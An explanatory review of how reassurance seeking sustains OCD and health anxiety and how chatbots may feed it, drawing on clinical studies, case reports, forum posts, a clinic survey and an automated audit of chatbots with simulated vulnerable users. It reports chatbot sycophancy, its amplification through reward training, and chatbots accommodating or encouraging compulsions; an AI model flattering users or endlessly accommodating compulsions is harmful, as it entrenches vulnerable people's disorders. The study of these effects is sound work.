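# Chatbot Reassurance and the Worsening of OCD and Health Anxiety

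## Why reassurance makes OCD and health anxiety worse

Reassurance seeking means repeatedly asking for confirmation that a feared thing is not true or will not happen. It is common in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and health anxiety, and therapists have long thought it helps keep both conditions going. People now also seek reassurance from chatbots, and Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) argue in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* that this may undermine treatment. Their argument extends psychologists' older account of reassurance between people.

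A person with OCD has obsessions or compulsions, and nearly always both. An obsession is an unwanted, recurring thought, image or urge that causes distress, such as the thought that the stove is still on or that a door handle carried HIV. A compulsion is a repeated physical or mental act that the person performs to relieve the distress or prevent the feared event. *Obsessive-compulsive disorder in the World Mental Health surveys* (Stein, Ruscio and colleagues, 2025) analysed face-to-face interviews with 26,136 adults in ten countries between 2005 and 2019, and found that 4.1% had met the criteria for OCD at some point in their lives and 3.0% in the previous twelve months. That the two figures are so close suggests that the disorder seldom goes away by itself. About three quarters of the cases were mild or very mild, and only one in five people with OCD had received any mental health treatment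 in the past year.

Health anxiety is excessive and persistent worry about having or getting a serious illness. DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, replaced the older term, hypochondriasis, with two diagnoses. *Relationship between Health-Anxiety and Cyberchondria* explains that patients who also have bodily symptoms now fall under somatic symptom disorder, and those who do not fall under illness anxiety disorder. Partly because of this split, it is harder to give a single prevalence figure for health anxiety than for OCD. In a longitudinal study by TePoel and colleagues, 751 of 5,315 participants (14%) scored in the pathological range on a health anxiety questionnaire, but a high score does not establish a diagnosis, and the sample may not represent the general population.

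Cyberchondria means repeatedly searching online for health information in a way that increases distress. It is a behaviour, not a diagnosis. *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum* (Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues, 2021) pooled 12 samples with 4,653 participants and found a correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety. In the individual studies it reviewed, correlations between cyberchondria and obsessive-compulsive symptoms ranged from 0.38 to 0.56. The three overlap a good deal, but statistical models that treat them as separate fit the data best.

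People with OCD and people with health anxiety seek reassurance for partly overlapping reasons. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed ten people with each condition for *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* Six in each group said they asked in order to prevent, or prepare for, a catastrophe. Six people with OCD also wanted certainty, which nobody with health anxiety mentioned. Seven people with OCD wanted to be less responsible if something went wrong, compared with two people with health anxiety. Those with health anxiety placed more value on doctors, scans and blood tests. People with OCD also usually recognise that an obsession is probably untrue, while people with health anxiety tend to find their worry perfectly reasonable. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these differences are.

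### The reassurance cycle

Suppose a woman who worries about her heart feels a flutter in her chest on the way to work. This triggers doubt. She thinks it was probably nothing, but it might have been the start of a heart attack. She rings her husband and asks whether he thinks she is all right. He says yes, and her anxiety drops. By lunchtime the doubt is back, perhaps in a new form (did she tell him that her arm ached too?), and she rings again.

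The people Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed described much the same pattern. Sixteen of the twenty sought reassurance every day. One woman with OCD felt immediate relief, then felt the fear return "like getting grabbed in the guts". A woman with health anxiety would leave the consulting room, think of something she had not asked the doctor, and start planning the next appointment.

Psychologists explain the repetition by negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour grows stronger because it removes something unpleasant. Even if the husband is right every time, his wife learns that asking gets rid of the feeling. She also never finds out what would have happened had she not asked. *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety* (Blakey and Abramowitz, 2016) traces this second point to a 1991 proposal by the psychologist Paul Salkovskis. He argued that patients can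 live through 25 panic attacks and still expect the next one to kill them because they treat each escape as a near miss and credit it to whatever precaution they took. Clinicians call such precautions, including reassurance seeking, safety behaviours, meaning anything a person does to reduce a feared danger or the anxiety about it.

Health anxiety fits the simple version of the cycle less well. All ten people with OCD in the interviews said that reassurance usually made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety did. Relief doesn't easily explain why the other half keep asking. Schenkel and colleagues suggest intermittent reinforcement, in which a behaviour persists because it is rewarded some of the time. Their evidence comes from online searching, which sometimes lowers anxiety and sometimes raises it. In one experiment, when people with high health anxiety moved from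 an ordinary explanation of a symptom to a serious illness, their anxiety rose in 55% of cases and fell in 17%. Occasional relief may be enough to keep them searching. This is still a hypothesis, because hardly any studies have followed the same person from one search to the next.

Many questions about symptoms are not part of the cycle. A man who asks a pharmacist whether he can take two medicines together and acts on the answer has asked a useful question. If he understood the answer but asks again an hour later because he can't stand the remaining doubt, he is seeking reassurance. Halldorsson and Salkovskis define excessive reassurance seeking by its purpose, which is to increase one's sense of certainty of being safe from harm. They contrast it with support seeking, where the purpose is to get help coping with distress. The purpose isn't always clear from the wording, and people can seek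 reassurance without asking a question. One woman with OCD got reassurance by calling someone into the bathroom to look at a tap that was supposedly behaving oddly. She wanted the other person to be the last to have seen the taps, so that a flood would not be her fault.

### Exposure, and what reassurance interrupts

Exposure and response prevention (ERP) is a treatment in which the patient faces what triggers the fear and refrains from the compulsion. For example, a man might ask his partner every evening whether he has a brain tumour, even though his doctor has examined his headaches and found nothing that needs treatment. He and his therapist begin by writing down a prediction he can test in an evening at home, such as "If I read about tumours and ask nobody, I will panic all night and lose control", rather than "I have a tumour", which he can't test that way. He then slowly reads a patient's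 account of a brain tumour. Afterwards he does not search, press his scalp, ask his partner or silently repeat what the doctor said. (All twenty people in the interviews reassured themselves as well as asking others.) In the morning he compares the night with his prediction. Later he repeats the exercise on a day when his head hurts, and again when he is alone in the house.

The older explanation of why this works is habituation. According to emotional processing theory, the exercise activates a stored link between the headache and disaster while supplying information that contradicts it. Fear declines during the session, and its peak gets lower from one session to the next. If the man asks his partner for reassurance after ten minutes, his fear falls because she has answered, and he never discovers that it would have fallen anyway.

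Blakey and Abramowitz describe why many researchers moved away from this view. A decline in fear during exposure did not reliably predict lasting improvement, and fear sometimes returned later or in a new place, even in patients who had habituated well. Inhibitory learning theory holds that exposure forms a new memory of safety, which competes with the old fear rather than erasing it. Treatment succeeds to the extent that the new memory overrides the old fear when the patient next meets the trigger. It helps when what happens differs greatly from what the patient predicted, when the patient practices in varied settings, and when they experience bearing distress.

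Reassurance can interfere with all three. If his partner says "it isn't a tumour" at nine o'clock, the man never tests his prediction about the night. Any safety he does learn may hold only when someone has told him he is fine. He also gets no evidence that he can tolerate not knowing.

A 2008 experiment by Powers and colleagues, which Blakey and Abramowitz review, shows something like the second problem. Students with a fear of enclosed spaces went through 30 minutes of exposure, some of them after taking a vitamin C tablet. Fear returned a week later in those who believed the tablet was a sedative, but not in the other exposure groups. Participants' lower confidence in their ability to cope accounted for the effect. However, the experiment tested a pill rather than reassurance from a spouse, and a later claustrophobia study by Sy and colleagues found no link between what participants credited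 for their safety and how well exposure worked.

### The evidence

ERP itself is well supported, though researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is. A meta-analysis of 24 studies by Ferrando and Selai found that ERP reduced symptom severity by 0.75 standard deviations more than control conditions did (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). *The Inflating Impact of Waiting-List Controls on Effect Size Estimates* (Laws, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2022) argues that such figures look larger when the comparison group is on a waiting list. *Obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Reid, Fineberg and colleagues, 2021) adds that many trials were too small and ignored the medication patients were taking. *A clinical significance analysis of manualised psychological interventions for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Rigby, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) used individual records of 1,667 patients from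 24 trials of several psychological treatments. Treated patients improved by 1.28 standard deviations and control patients by 0.30.

None of this isolates the effect of reassurance, because a trial of the whole package can't show how much of the gain came from giving up one compulsion. Patients can also improve with a different treatment. In *Randomized trial of the efficacy of trial-based cognitive therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, average scores on the standard 40-point severity scale fell from 26.8 to 15.2 with ERP, and from 24.9 to 13.2 with a form of cognitive therapy.

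Studies of reassurance seeking itself are fewer and weaker. Haciomeroglu (2020), in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, gave questionnaires to 53 patients with OCD and 591 students and university staff. The patients scored higher on how many sources they consulted, how much they trusted them, how often they repeated a question and how carefully they attended to the answer. Their average score for repetition was 2.44 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.74 for the students and staff. The paper does not test these differences, and the groups were poorly matched, since the patients were on average nine years older and mostly men, while the comparison group was mostly women. Among the patients, overall symptom severity predicted how carefully they attended to the answer but none of the other measures, including repetition, where a link would be most expected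 if more asking meant worse OCD. Haciomeroglu attributes this to the small sample, which may be right. Patients with more severe obsessions did repeat questions more often. Even so, a single round of questionnaires cannot show whether asking worsens the symptoms or the symptoms prompt the asking.

The same difficulty affects research on accommodation, which means taking part in another person's compulsions, for example by repeatedly answering the same fearful question. Zaboski and colleagues summarise the literature as showing that symptoms often worsen and treatment often works less well when relatives accommodate. Halldorsson and Salkovskis say more cautiously that accommodation "may impact" on outcomes. More severely ill patients presumably press their families harder to accommodate them, which could explain some of the association.

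In research by Hedtke and colleagues, reviewed in *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD*, anxious children who relied more on safety behaviours during exposure, such as repeatedly asking for verbal reassurance, improved less. The effect was medium-sized. *The role of safety behaviors in panic disorder treatment* found that safety behaviours directed at other people predicted a poorer response at one of two treatment sites, while those that relied on objects did not predict response at either. Neither study was about OCD alone.

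Although reassurance makes OCD and health anxiety worse, families should not necessarily just stop giving it. All twenty people whom Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed became more fearful when they could not get reassurance, and some with OCD felt angry or abandoned. Most kept asking or turned to somebody else. The researchers compare withholding reassurance to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively. They prefer to help patients seek support instead, which a partner can give by acknowledging the distress without saying whether the danger is real. People with health anxiety may need to learn how to do this, because seven of the ten interviewed could not recall ever seeking support for it.

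Before chatbots, people could already seek reassurance through online searches, without relying on a relative who might tire of answering. White and Horvitz examined the search logs of 515 people in 2009 and found that 78% of medical queries contained a symptom that the person looked up again within two weeks. It is less clear whether searching makes health anxiety worse. *Impact of Cyberchondria on Health and Quality of Life* (Yang and Xu, 2025) covers 87 studies, all of which measured their participants only once. TePoel and colleagues measured people repeatedly, at two-month intervals. Among the 4,564 with lower health anxiety, more searching predicted later increases in anxiety, and more anxiety predicted later increases in searching. Among the 751 in the pathological range, neither predicted the other. Schenkel and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that searching maintains established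 health anxiety without increasing it. The same data could also mean that searching makes little difference once the anxiety is severe, or that its effects come and go in less than two months.

The most direct causal evidence comes from an experiment by Olatunji and colleagues with 60 participants, in which people without a disorder performed safety behaviours daily for a week, including checking the body, asking doctors and searching online. These behaviours strengthened beliefs about threat and increased symptoms of health anxiety. Blakey and Abramowitz count the experiment as support for the idea that people infer danger from their own precautions, but note that such studies rely on self-report and on samples without a clinical disorder. Asking was also only one of several behaviours, so the experiment does not isolate its effect.

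### The dispute over safety behaviours

Researchers disagree about whether safety behaviours undermine exposure. Rachman, Radomsky and Shafran (2008), in *Safety behaviour*, argued that "judicious use" of them can help, especially early in treatment. Many people refuse exposure or drop out, and some patients will touch a dirty surface only if they can wear gloves. Later experiments gave this argument some support. People with a fear of contamination came closer to what they feared when they could wear gloves, and found the exercise more acceptable. In another study, participants who cleaned their hands with a wipe after every contact lost about as much fear as those who did not, though some of the fear had returned by the follow-up.

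A 2016 meta-analysis by Meulders and colleagues found no strong evidence for either removing safety behaviours or adding them. Blakey and Abramowitz reviewed much of the same literature and supported, with reservations, the traditional view that safety behaviours tend to interfere with treatment and that therapists should phase them out as soon as the patient is willing. *A randomized controlled trial of the judicious use of safety behaviors* (Blakey, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2019) later concluded that therapists may not need to worry if a patient won't give up a safety behaviour at once, provided that the patient still tests the feared prediction directly and understands that the behaviour has to go eventually (quoted in Psychology Tools' *Safety-Seeking Behaviors / Safety Behaviors*).

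Reassurance has trouble meeting that proviso. A patient wearing gloves can still find out a good deal, but an answer to "could this be a tumour?" directly settles the prediction. In 67 people with a fear of contamination, Goetz and Lee found that using a tissue to prevent contact interfered with exposure, while using hand sanitiser after contact did not. Reassurance after an exercise might seem comparable to the sanitiser, but an illness fear concerns something that has not happened yet, so the prediction is usually still unresolved when the patient gets the answer. This is an inference from related cases, and a therapist could fairly reply that one planned answer early in treatment is very different from twenty a day.

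Hardly any of the experiments in the dispute tested reassurance from another person. The closest are three studies of claustrophobia in which participants in a small chamber could speak to the experimenter. In two of them, with 72 and 46 participants, safety aids made exposure less effective. In the third, by Sy and colleagues, with 58 participants, having the aids available made exposure less effective whether or not people used them. All three studies also provided an open window or an unlocked door, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from being able to talk to the experimenter.

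## How a chatbot feeds reassurance seeking

A writer in New York who has OCD was worried that her partner would die on a plane, so she asked ChatGPT what the chances were. ChatGPT answered that it was very unlikely. She then wondered whether a crash was more likely with this kind of plane, and then on this kind of route. She said the answers "make you feel like you're digging to somewhere", and she kept asking for two hours although she knew it wasn't helping. She described the conversation to a journalist at Vox in June 2025, and the article also appeared as QOSHE's *ChatGPT and OCD are a dangerous combo* (2025).

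"Very unlikely" was correct for flights in general, but her partner's flight might be different. She could ask about the aircraft, then the route, and still be unsure about the weather, the airline and the crew. No honest answer could rule out all risk, which is what people with OCD are often trying to do when they ask. Each reply therefore left a slightly narrower doubt, which she could put to ChatGPT straight away.

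### Five properties of an answer

Zaboski and colleagues use the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty in a patient's surroundings that corrective learning needs. In ERP the patient has to refrain from the compulsion, but the surroundings can make this easier or harder. They argue that even a patient who tolerates distress well and has a good treatment plan can fail to learn if she gets an immediate answer to every question. Five properties of a source of answers determine how much friction it leaves: how fast the answer arrives, how certain it seems, how closely it fits the particular fear, how hard it is to ask, and how many times the person can ask before the source declines to answer.

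They use these properties to compare chatbots with relatives. Search engines belong in the comparison too, since people were already using them to seek reassurance. *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD* (Friars and Flynn, 2025), a letter by two psychiatrists in Dublin, contrasts chatbots with static web pages and with other people, whose patience is finite.

| Property | Relative or doctor | Search engine | Chatbot |
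| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | When the person is free, or at the next appointment | Seconds, plus the time it takes to read the pages | Seconds |
| Apparent certainty | Depends on what the person knows, and hesitation shows | Pages may disagree with one another | Fluent and often unhesitating, though some products hedge |
| Fit to the particular fear | Good at first, but few people will discuss every new detail | Pages address a general reader | Each reply takes up the details of the latest question |
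| Cost of asking | Embarrassment, guilt, the other person's frustration | Effort of searching and comparing | Little effort, and nobody to annoy |
| Repeats allowed | Until the person tires or refuses | No fixed limit, but the pages stay much the same | Few limits, and the wording changes each time |

A chatbot differs from a relative on all five properties, but from a search engine mainly in how closely the answer fits and how certain it seems. Lisa Levine, a psychologist interviewed by Vox, expects ChatGPT to replace Googling as a compulsion and to be more reinforcing "because you can ask such specific questions". She also thinks people assume that its answers are always correct. Some of her clients already use ChatGPT compulsively, but her comparison with Googling is a forecast. The table also lists clinicians' expectations rather than measured effects.

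A chatbot can provide some of what patients want from a person who reassures them. Halldorsson and Salkovskis's interviewees wanted the other person to look confident and show that they had considered the question carefully. One woman with OCD would not accept "Yeah it's fine" from someone who wasn't really listening. A chatbot's reply usually addresses the details of the question, which can read like careful attention. However, the interviewees with OCD also watched people's faces and body language to judge whether they were telling the truth. A chatbot has no face to watch and can't carry out the medical tests that people with health anxiety value, so some patients may find it a poor substitute.

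### Certainty on demand

Zaboski and colleagues propose three ways chatbots could interfere with exposure. They base the argument on the resemblance between a chatbot and an accommodating relative. As of September 2026, no study had tested whether reassurance from a chatbot weakens inhibitory learning.

One way a chatbot feeds reassurance seeking is by offering an exaggerated form of ordinary reassurance. A young herring gull will peck harder at a large enough painted model of a beak than at its own parent's beak. Ethologists call this kind of exaggerated trigger a supernormal stimulus. Zaboski and colleagues think that a chatbot may exaggerate how certain reassurance seems. A husband who says that the door is locked has limited knowledge and may hesitate. He answers once or twice, and his wife has to accept whatever certainty he offers. With a chatbot, she can rephrase the question or regenerate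 the answer until it matches her doubt.

There is some indirect evidence that chatbots have become less cautious in one way. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested a series of language models on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times, and counted how often the models stated that they were not medical professionals. The share of answers with this disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the only 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 0.97% for the 2025 models, which date from early that year. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer. The decline doesn't establish that chatbots now sound more certain about the medical question itself, because an answer can omit the disclaimer and still express plenty of doubt.

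### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Zaboski and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks whether he could have caught HIV by touching a door handle. A sycophantic model may accept his view of the threat, list some remote ways he could have been infected, and add a few soothing words. This leaves his prediction of danger intact, whereas a therapist would have tried to arrange an experience that contradicted it. Vinh, Goodman and Sherrill (2026) raise the same concern in *Psychiatry's Blind Spot*, a commentary that offers no data on OCD. They argue that chatbots may mirror a user's moods and beliefs to keep the conversation going, while a good therapist knows when to push back.

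Sycophancy comes partly from training. Developers ask raters to choose the better of two answers, and use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to favour agreement. Raters may prefer these answers because agreement seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake.

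Even a modest lean can grow during the adjustment, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. In an idealised version of the process, the new probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x* is proportional to

π_base(*y* | *x*) × e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*))

where π_base is the original probability, *r* is the reward score, and β is how strongly the developers optimise for reward. To take an invented example, suppose the original model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the usual statistical model of such comparisons, agreement then earns about 0.41 more reward than correction. If β is 5, the odds of agreement rise from 1:1 to about 7.6:1, and the model agrees 88% of the time.

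Raters don't always favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing answers by reward made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common where correcting answers scored higher. The questions came from general-knowledge tests, so the results don't show how raters would judge answers to a frightened person.

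Sycophancy also varies among commercial chatbots. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). A year later, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). Both subjects overlap with common obsessions, such as whether a fiancé is the right person or whether one has done something immoral. But the figures cover users in general, and Anthropic excluded questions that sought objective information, which would rule out most questions about plane crashes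 or moles.

It is also hard to say what pleasing someone with OCD would mean. The woman in the Vox article feared a crash and wanted to hear that there wouldn't be one. The chatbot could have agreed with her fear by dwelling on the danger, but its first answer gave her the reassurance she wanted by calling a crash "very unlikely." That answer was accurate and contradicted her fear, so sycophancy does not explain why she asked again.

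### Accommodation without fatigue

Her conversation fits the remaining route better. Relatives who answer ritual questions help keep the disorder going, but they can also refuse, negotiate or join in the treatment. Zaboski and colleagues argue that a chatbot takes over the relative's role without these limits. It doesn't reliably detect that its reassurance may be part of the disorder, and a therapist can't recruit it into a treatment plan as she could a husband, though this varies between products. Friars and Flynn note that a chatbot gives none of the social cues that signal "enough is enough", and suggest that cycles that once ended on their own may now continue. The Vox article gives the example of a friend who, after hearing the same question 50 times, would probably realise that something was wrong.

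Human limits may be weaker than this suggests, since few of the people Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed stopped seeking reassurance when someone refused it. Only half of the twenty said their asking frustrated other people, and half felt it had strengthened their relationships. A chatbot may therefore remove a limit that some patients had already found ways around. It could make more difference to someone who lives alone, or whose family has learned in therapy to stop answering.

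### When the answer is correct and careful

Ashton B., a hypothetical 17-year-old in a teaching case, is afraid of skin cancer, for which his father had treatment when Ashton was about ten. The case comes from the Society of Digital Psychiatry's *SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use*, a course for clinicians that ran in June 2026. Ledley and Granof (2026), who helped run the course, describe the cases in *What SODP's Learning Collaborative Revealed* as "hypothetical composites, not real patients". Ashton's case therefore can't count as evidence that a chatbot has harmed anyone, but it shows how a careful answer might harm someone.

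At 15, Ashton was spending about three hours a day checking his skin and asking his parents for reassurance several times daily. A year of ERP helped a great deal. At 17 he got worse over two months and eventually told his psychologist that he had been secretly uploading photos of marks on his skin to a chatbot. The chatbot consistently suggested that the marks were not obviously concerning. His relief was brief, and new marks led to more checking.

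JMIR Publications, which hosts the course materials, also provides a transcript of one fourteen-minute conversation. Ashton sends a photograph and asks whether the spot is skin cancer. The chatbot replies that it can't diagnose cancer from a photograph, notes that the spot looks small and fairly symmetrical, and lists the usual warning signs. It asks how big the spot is and whether it has changed, and invites him to send a sharper close-up with a ruler or coin for scale. Eight minutes later he sends a close-up with a pen beside the spot.

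In its second reply, the chatbot says the spot "doesn't look obviously concerning", adds that this does not rule out cancer, and suggests comparing photographs in one to three months. It also asks Ashton's age and whether the spot is new, to help estimate "how reassuring or concerning this is". Ashton gives his age, mentions his father's cancer, and writes that he just wants to know if the spot is cancerous. The chatbot answers that skin cancer is uncommon at 17 but not impossible. It asks what type his father had and whether his parents have noticed the mole before, and advises him to photograph it with a ruler, record the date and check again in about a month.

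These replies would be good advice for most teenagers who had found a new mole. Ashton says he is scared but never mentions OCD, and the Society of Digital Psychiatry itself describes the replies as "measured and medically reasonable". But for someone who compulsively checks his skin, each reply also prompts more checking, because it gives him a reason to take the next photograph and a date on which to start again.

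Ashton's chatbot hedges throughout, yet he keeps asking, which complicates the idea that certainty causes the harm. Zaboski and colleagues expect a model that hedges to erode friction less because it leaves more of the doubt in place. Their expectation could still hold if hedging helps only when the person then stops asking. Having to wait until his next therapy session gives Ashton a chance to learn that he can bear the doubt, but when he can ask the chatbot again within a minute, the doubt may simply prompt another question.

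The Society asks clinicians on the course whether the content of the reply matters or whether the act of checking is the whole problem. In this conversation, the content probably matters somewhat. The chatbot could have given Ashton the same medical information and advised him to see a dermatologist if he was worried, without asking for another picture. He could still have uploaded one.

This can happen without him feeling attached to the chatbot. He regards it as "like a google search" and is offended when his psychologist asks whether he thinks of it as a friend. He feels guilty about going behind his parents' back and ashamed of relying on AI. But the shame leads him to hide what he is doing, so his parents, who had been helping with his ERP exercises, cannot respond to it.

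### Where the argument is weaker

Zaboski and colleagues accept that a person who answered instantly, with certainty, on demand and without limit would erode friction in the same way as a chatbot. They also don't regard friction as good in itself, since surroundings that never answered a question would not be ideal. A clinician has to judge how much uncertainty a patient should face.

Chatbots differ, and companies can change them without notice. Even two patients who used the same chatbot in the same month may have had quite different conversations. Zaboski and colleagues therefore limit their claim to systems with the properties they describe. They suggest testing whether a given product has those properties at the time.

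The argument also applies better to some disorders than to others, and it is strongest for OCD. In body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, patients can upload photographs and ask for comparisons indefinitely. The argument is weaker for hoarding, because a chatbot can keep suggesting things to check before a person throws something away but can't give the physical help that relatives often do. Health anxiety as a separate diagnosis lies outside the framework, which covers fears of illness as obsessions and refers to research on cyberchondria. Extending the argument to health anxiety requires a further inference, particularly because reassurance brings relief less reliably there than in OCD.

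Zaboski and colleagues expect their account to fit hair pulling and skin picking least well, because relief there comes mainly from the act and its sensations, which a chatbot can't supply. A chatbot might still make the behaviour seem normal. If their proposed assessment picked up little in these patients, they would take that as a sign that it detects reassurance seeking specifically and not just heavy chatbot use.

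## The evidence from clinics, users and tests of chatbots

Most public warnings about chatbots and OCD come from therapists talking about their own patients. Lisa Levine told Vox in June 2025 that some of her clients already used ChatGPT compulsively. Elias Aboujaoude has given an interview about his patients at Stanford. In April 2026 The Atlantic reported similar concerns from four therapists and described George Mallon, who spent 100 hours asking a chatbot about cancer.

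These accounts are good evidence that some people use chatbots this way. They can't show how many do, because therapists mostly see people whose symptoms bring them to treatment, not those who asked a chatbot once and felt better. There are also fewer independent reports than a web search suggests, since sites such as QOSHE republish the same articles. Mallon's 100 hours show that a chatbot will keep answering for far longer than a relative would. But someone that preoccupied with cancer might otherwise have spent much of that time on a search engine.

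### A patient called Hailey

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes the case of "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s who has generalised anxiety disorder and depression, not OCD. In the summer of 2024, her boss suggested that staff use AI to keep customer emails consistent. Two years later she was using ChatGPT for about 90% of her professional emails. She also asked it what a boyfriend's message meant, whether an ex would come back, and whether she should have heard from a graduate school by now. She asked several times a day when her life was uncertain, but could go for days without asking at other times. Asking about her applications made her more distressed, yet she found it hard to stop.

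Hailey knew that chatbots tend to flatter their users, and told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers. She then asked whether it was just saying what she wanted to hear. When ChatGPT began a reply by warning her that it would be hard to read, she trusted the reply more. Because she knew about sycophancy, she also sought reassurance that the last answer had been honest.

Armstrong thinks the chatbot probably reinforced Hailey's anxiety, because it kept answering when a friend would have tired. But Armstrong used no standardised measures, relied on her own observations and Hailey's account, and says the case cannot establish cause. Hailey had doubted her own judgement and sought reassurance from other people long before she used ChatGPT. She told her therapist she could no longer write a sentence unaided, but when asked, she decided she had lost confidence rather than ability. The case suggests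 that this kind of use isn't confined to OCD, but it provides little evidence about whether a chatbot makes OCD worse.

### What users say

Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, searched a Reddit forum about OCD for "AI" or "ChatGPT", sorted the results by relevance and analysed the first 100 suitable posts. Thirty-five described obsessions about AI, 31 described compulsions that involved it, and 38 were other discussions, with some posts in more than one group. Sixteen of the 35 posts about obsessions expressed existential fears, for example that AI would destroy the world. In the posts about compulsions, people used chatbots to seek reassurance, to confess, or to have decisions made for them. Many of the other discussions warned readers not to use AI for reassurance.

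Several posts match what clinicians have described. (Barkhuff reworded all the quotations so the writers couldn't be traced.) One person's friends seemed to think the OCD had improved, but the person was now taking the questions to ChatGPT. Another admitted to asking ChatGPT about life decisions to avoid repeatedly asking their parents. A third found Google reassuring too, but said "it doesn't get into the specifics the way ChatGPT does". The AI answers that now appear automatically in web searches kept drawing a fourth person into new obsessions, so for them a search engine was no longer very different from a chatbot.

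Other posters disagreed or had different experiences. One wrote that asking AI for reassurance always ended an OCD spiral, and expected the forum to dislike this. Another said that confessing to ChatGPT had helped a lot, but panicked after realising the conversations weren't private. One user reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions entirely, and another said that a chatbot had encouraged compulsions.

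The reports from people who felt helped are compatible with the clinicians' view, because on the standard account relief is what keeps a person asking. But if relief and distress both count as signs of harm, users' posts can't show whether chatbots are harmful. That would require knowing how the same people were doing some months later. Barkhuff concludes that chatbots in their current form harm people with OCD, but bases this mainly on the general finding that accommodation is associated with worse symptoms. One forum poster had felt more anxious since starting to use ChatGPT for reassurance, and asked whether ChatGPT was the reason.

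The study can't show how common any of this is, because Barkhuff searched only for posts that mentioned AI. Barkhuff, who has OCD, also categorised the posts alone. Barkhuff gives the collection date as January 2025, which is probably a misprint for January 2026, since 60 of the posts are from 2025 and seven are from 2026. The posts go back to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the chatbot that refused to reassure one user may have been a much later version than the one that encouraged another.

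### Patients at a German clinic

A survey of patients gives a better idea of how common chatbot use is, though not among people with OCD specifically. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, asked people making a first visit to a psychotherapy clinic in Essen whether they had ever consulted an AI chatbot about mental health. Of the 812 who answered between October 2025 and March 2026, 245 (30.1%) had. Use was about as common among patients already in psychotherapy as among those who had never had any.

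Anxiety disorders were more common among the users (22%) than among the other patients (14.1%). The odds of having an anxiety diagnosis were 1.72 times as high for users (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 2.53), and adjusting for age, sex, education and other diagnoses barely changed this. Diel and colleagues suggest reassurance seeking, rumination and avoidance as possible reasons, but they didn't measure any of them. Some patients used chatbots for relaxation exercises or to get through a panic attack, which could produce the same association.

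OCD was not among the five groups of diagnoses the researchers compared. Only three patients had been diagnosed with hypochondriacal disorder, the nearest equivalent to health anxiety. Somatoform disorders, the wider group that includes it, were less common among users than among other patients, but much of that difference was due to age. The wording of the question may also have hidden some health anxiety, because someone who asks ChatGPT about a lump may not think of this as consulting it about mental health.

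The patients' written comments suggest that such questions were not rare. Of the 100 people who described their experiences, nine mentioned physical symptoms. One wrote that, when anxious, they would ask what enlarged lymph nodes feel like and whether it could be cancer. Another used the chatbot "really way too much" and couldn't stop. Of 121 patients who had turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis, 82 said it hadn't helped.

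### An audit with simulated patients

*Vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined what chatbots write to vulnerable users, which surveys and forum posts don't show. It used an automated audit called SIM-VAIL, in which a language model played users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment. Each simulated user also had one of six aims, such as getting reassurance, becoming dependent on the chatbot, or getting help with something risky. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

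Each conversation had at most ten messages and ten replies. A second language model then scored it from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental health risk, including a general rating of "concerning behaviour" and how far the chatbot had reinforced avoidance or reassurance loops.

Concerning behaviour was highest with users who had psychosis or mania, and lowest with those who had OCD. Among the six aims, it was lowest when users wanted reassurance or quick relief. These results seem to weaken the clinicians' argument, but the scores rose when a user with OCD sought dependence or help with risky actions, and both of those aims involve inviting the chatbot to accommodate the disorder. The instructions have the "dependence" user tell the chatbot how calming its reassurance is, and gradually imply a need to check in whenever anxiety rises. They have the "risky action" user ask for help in making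 checking, cleaning or mental rituals more efficient.

In a separate case, the user with OCD sought reassurance in the most direct way, asking for guarantees that a feared event wouldn't happen and asking again whenever the doubt returned. The chatbots apparently did fairly well with this user, which is evidence against the idea that they will reassure anyone endlessly.

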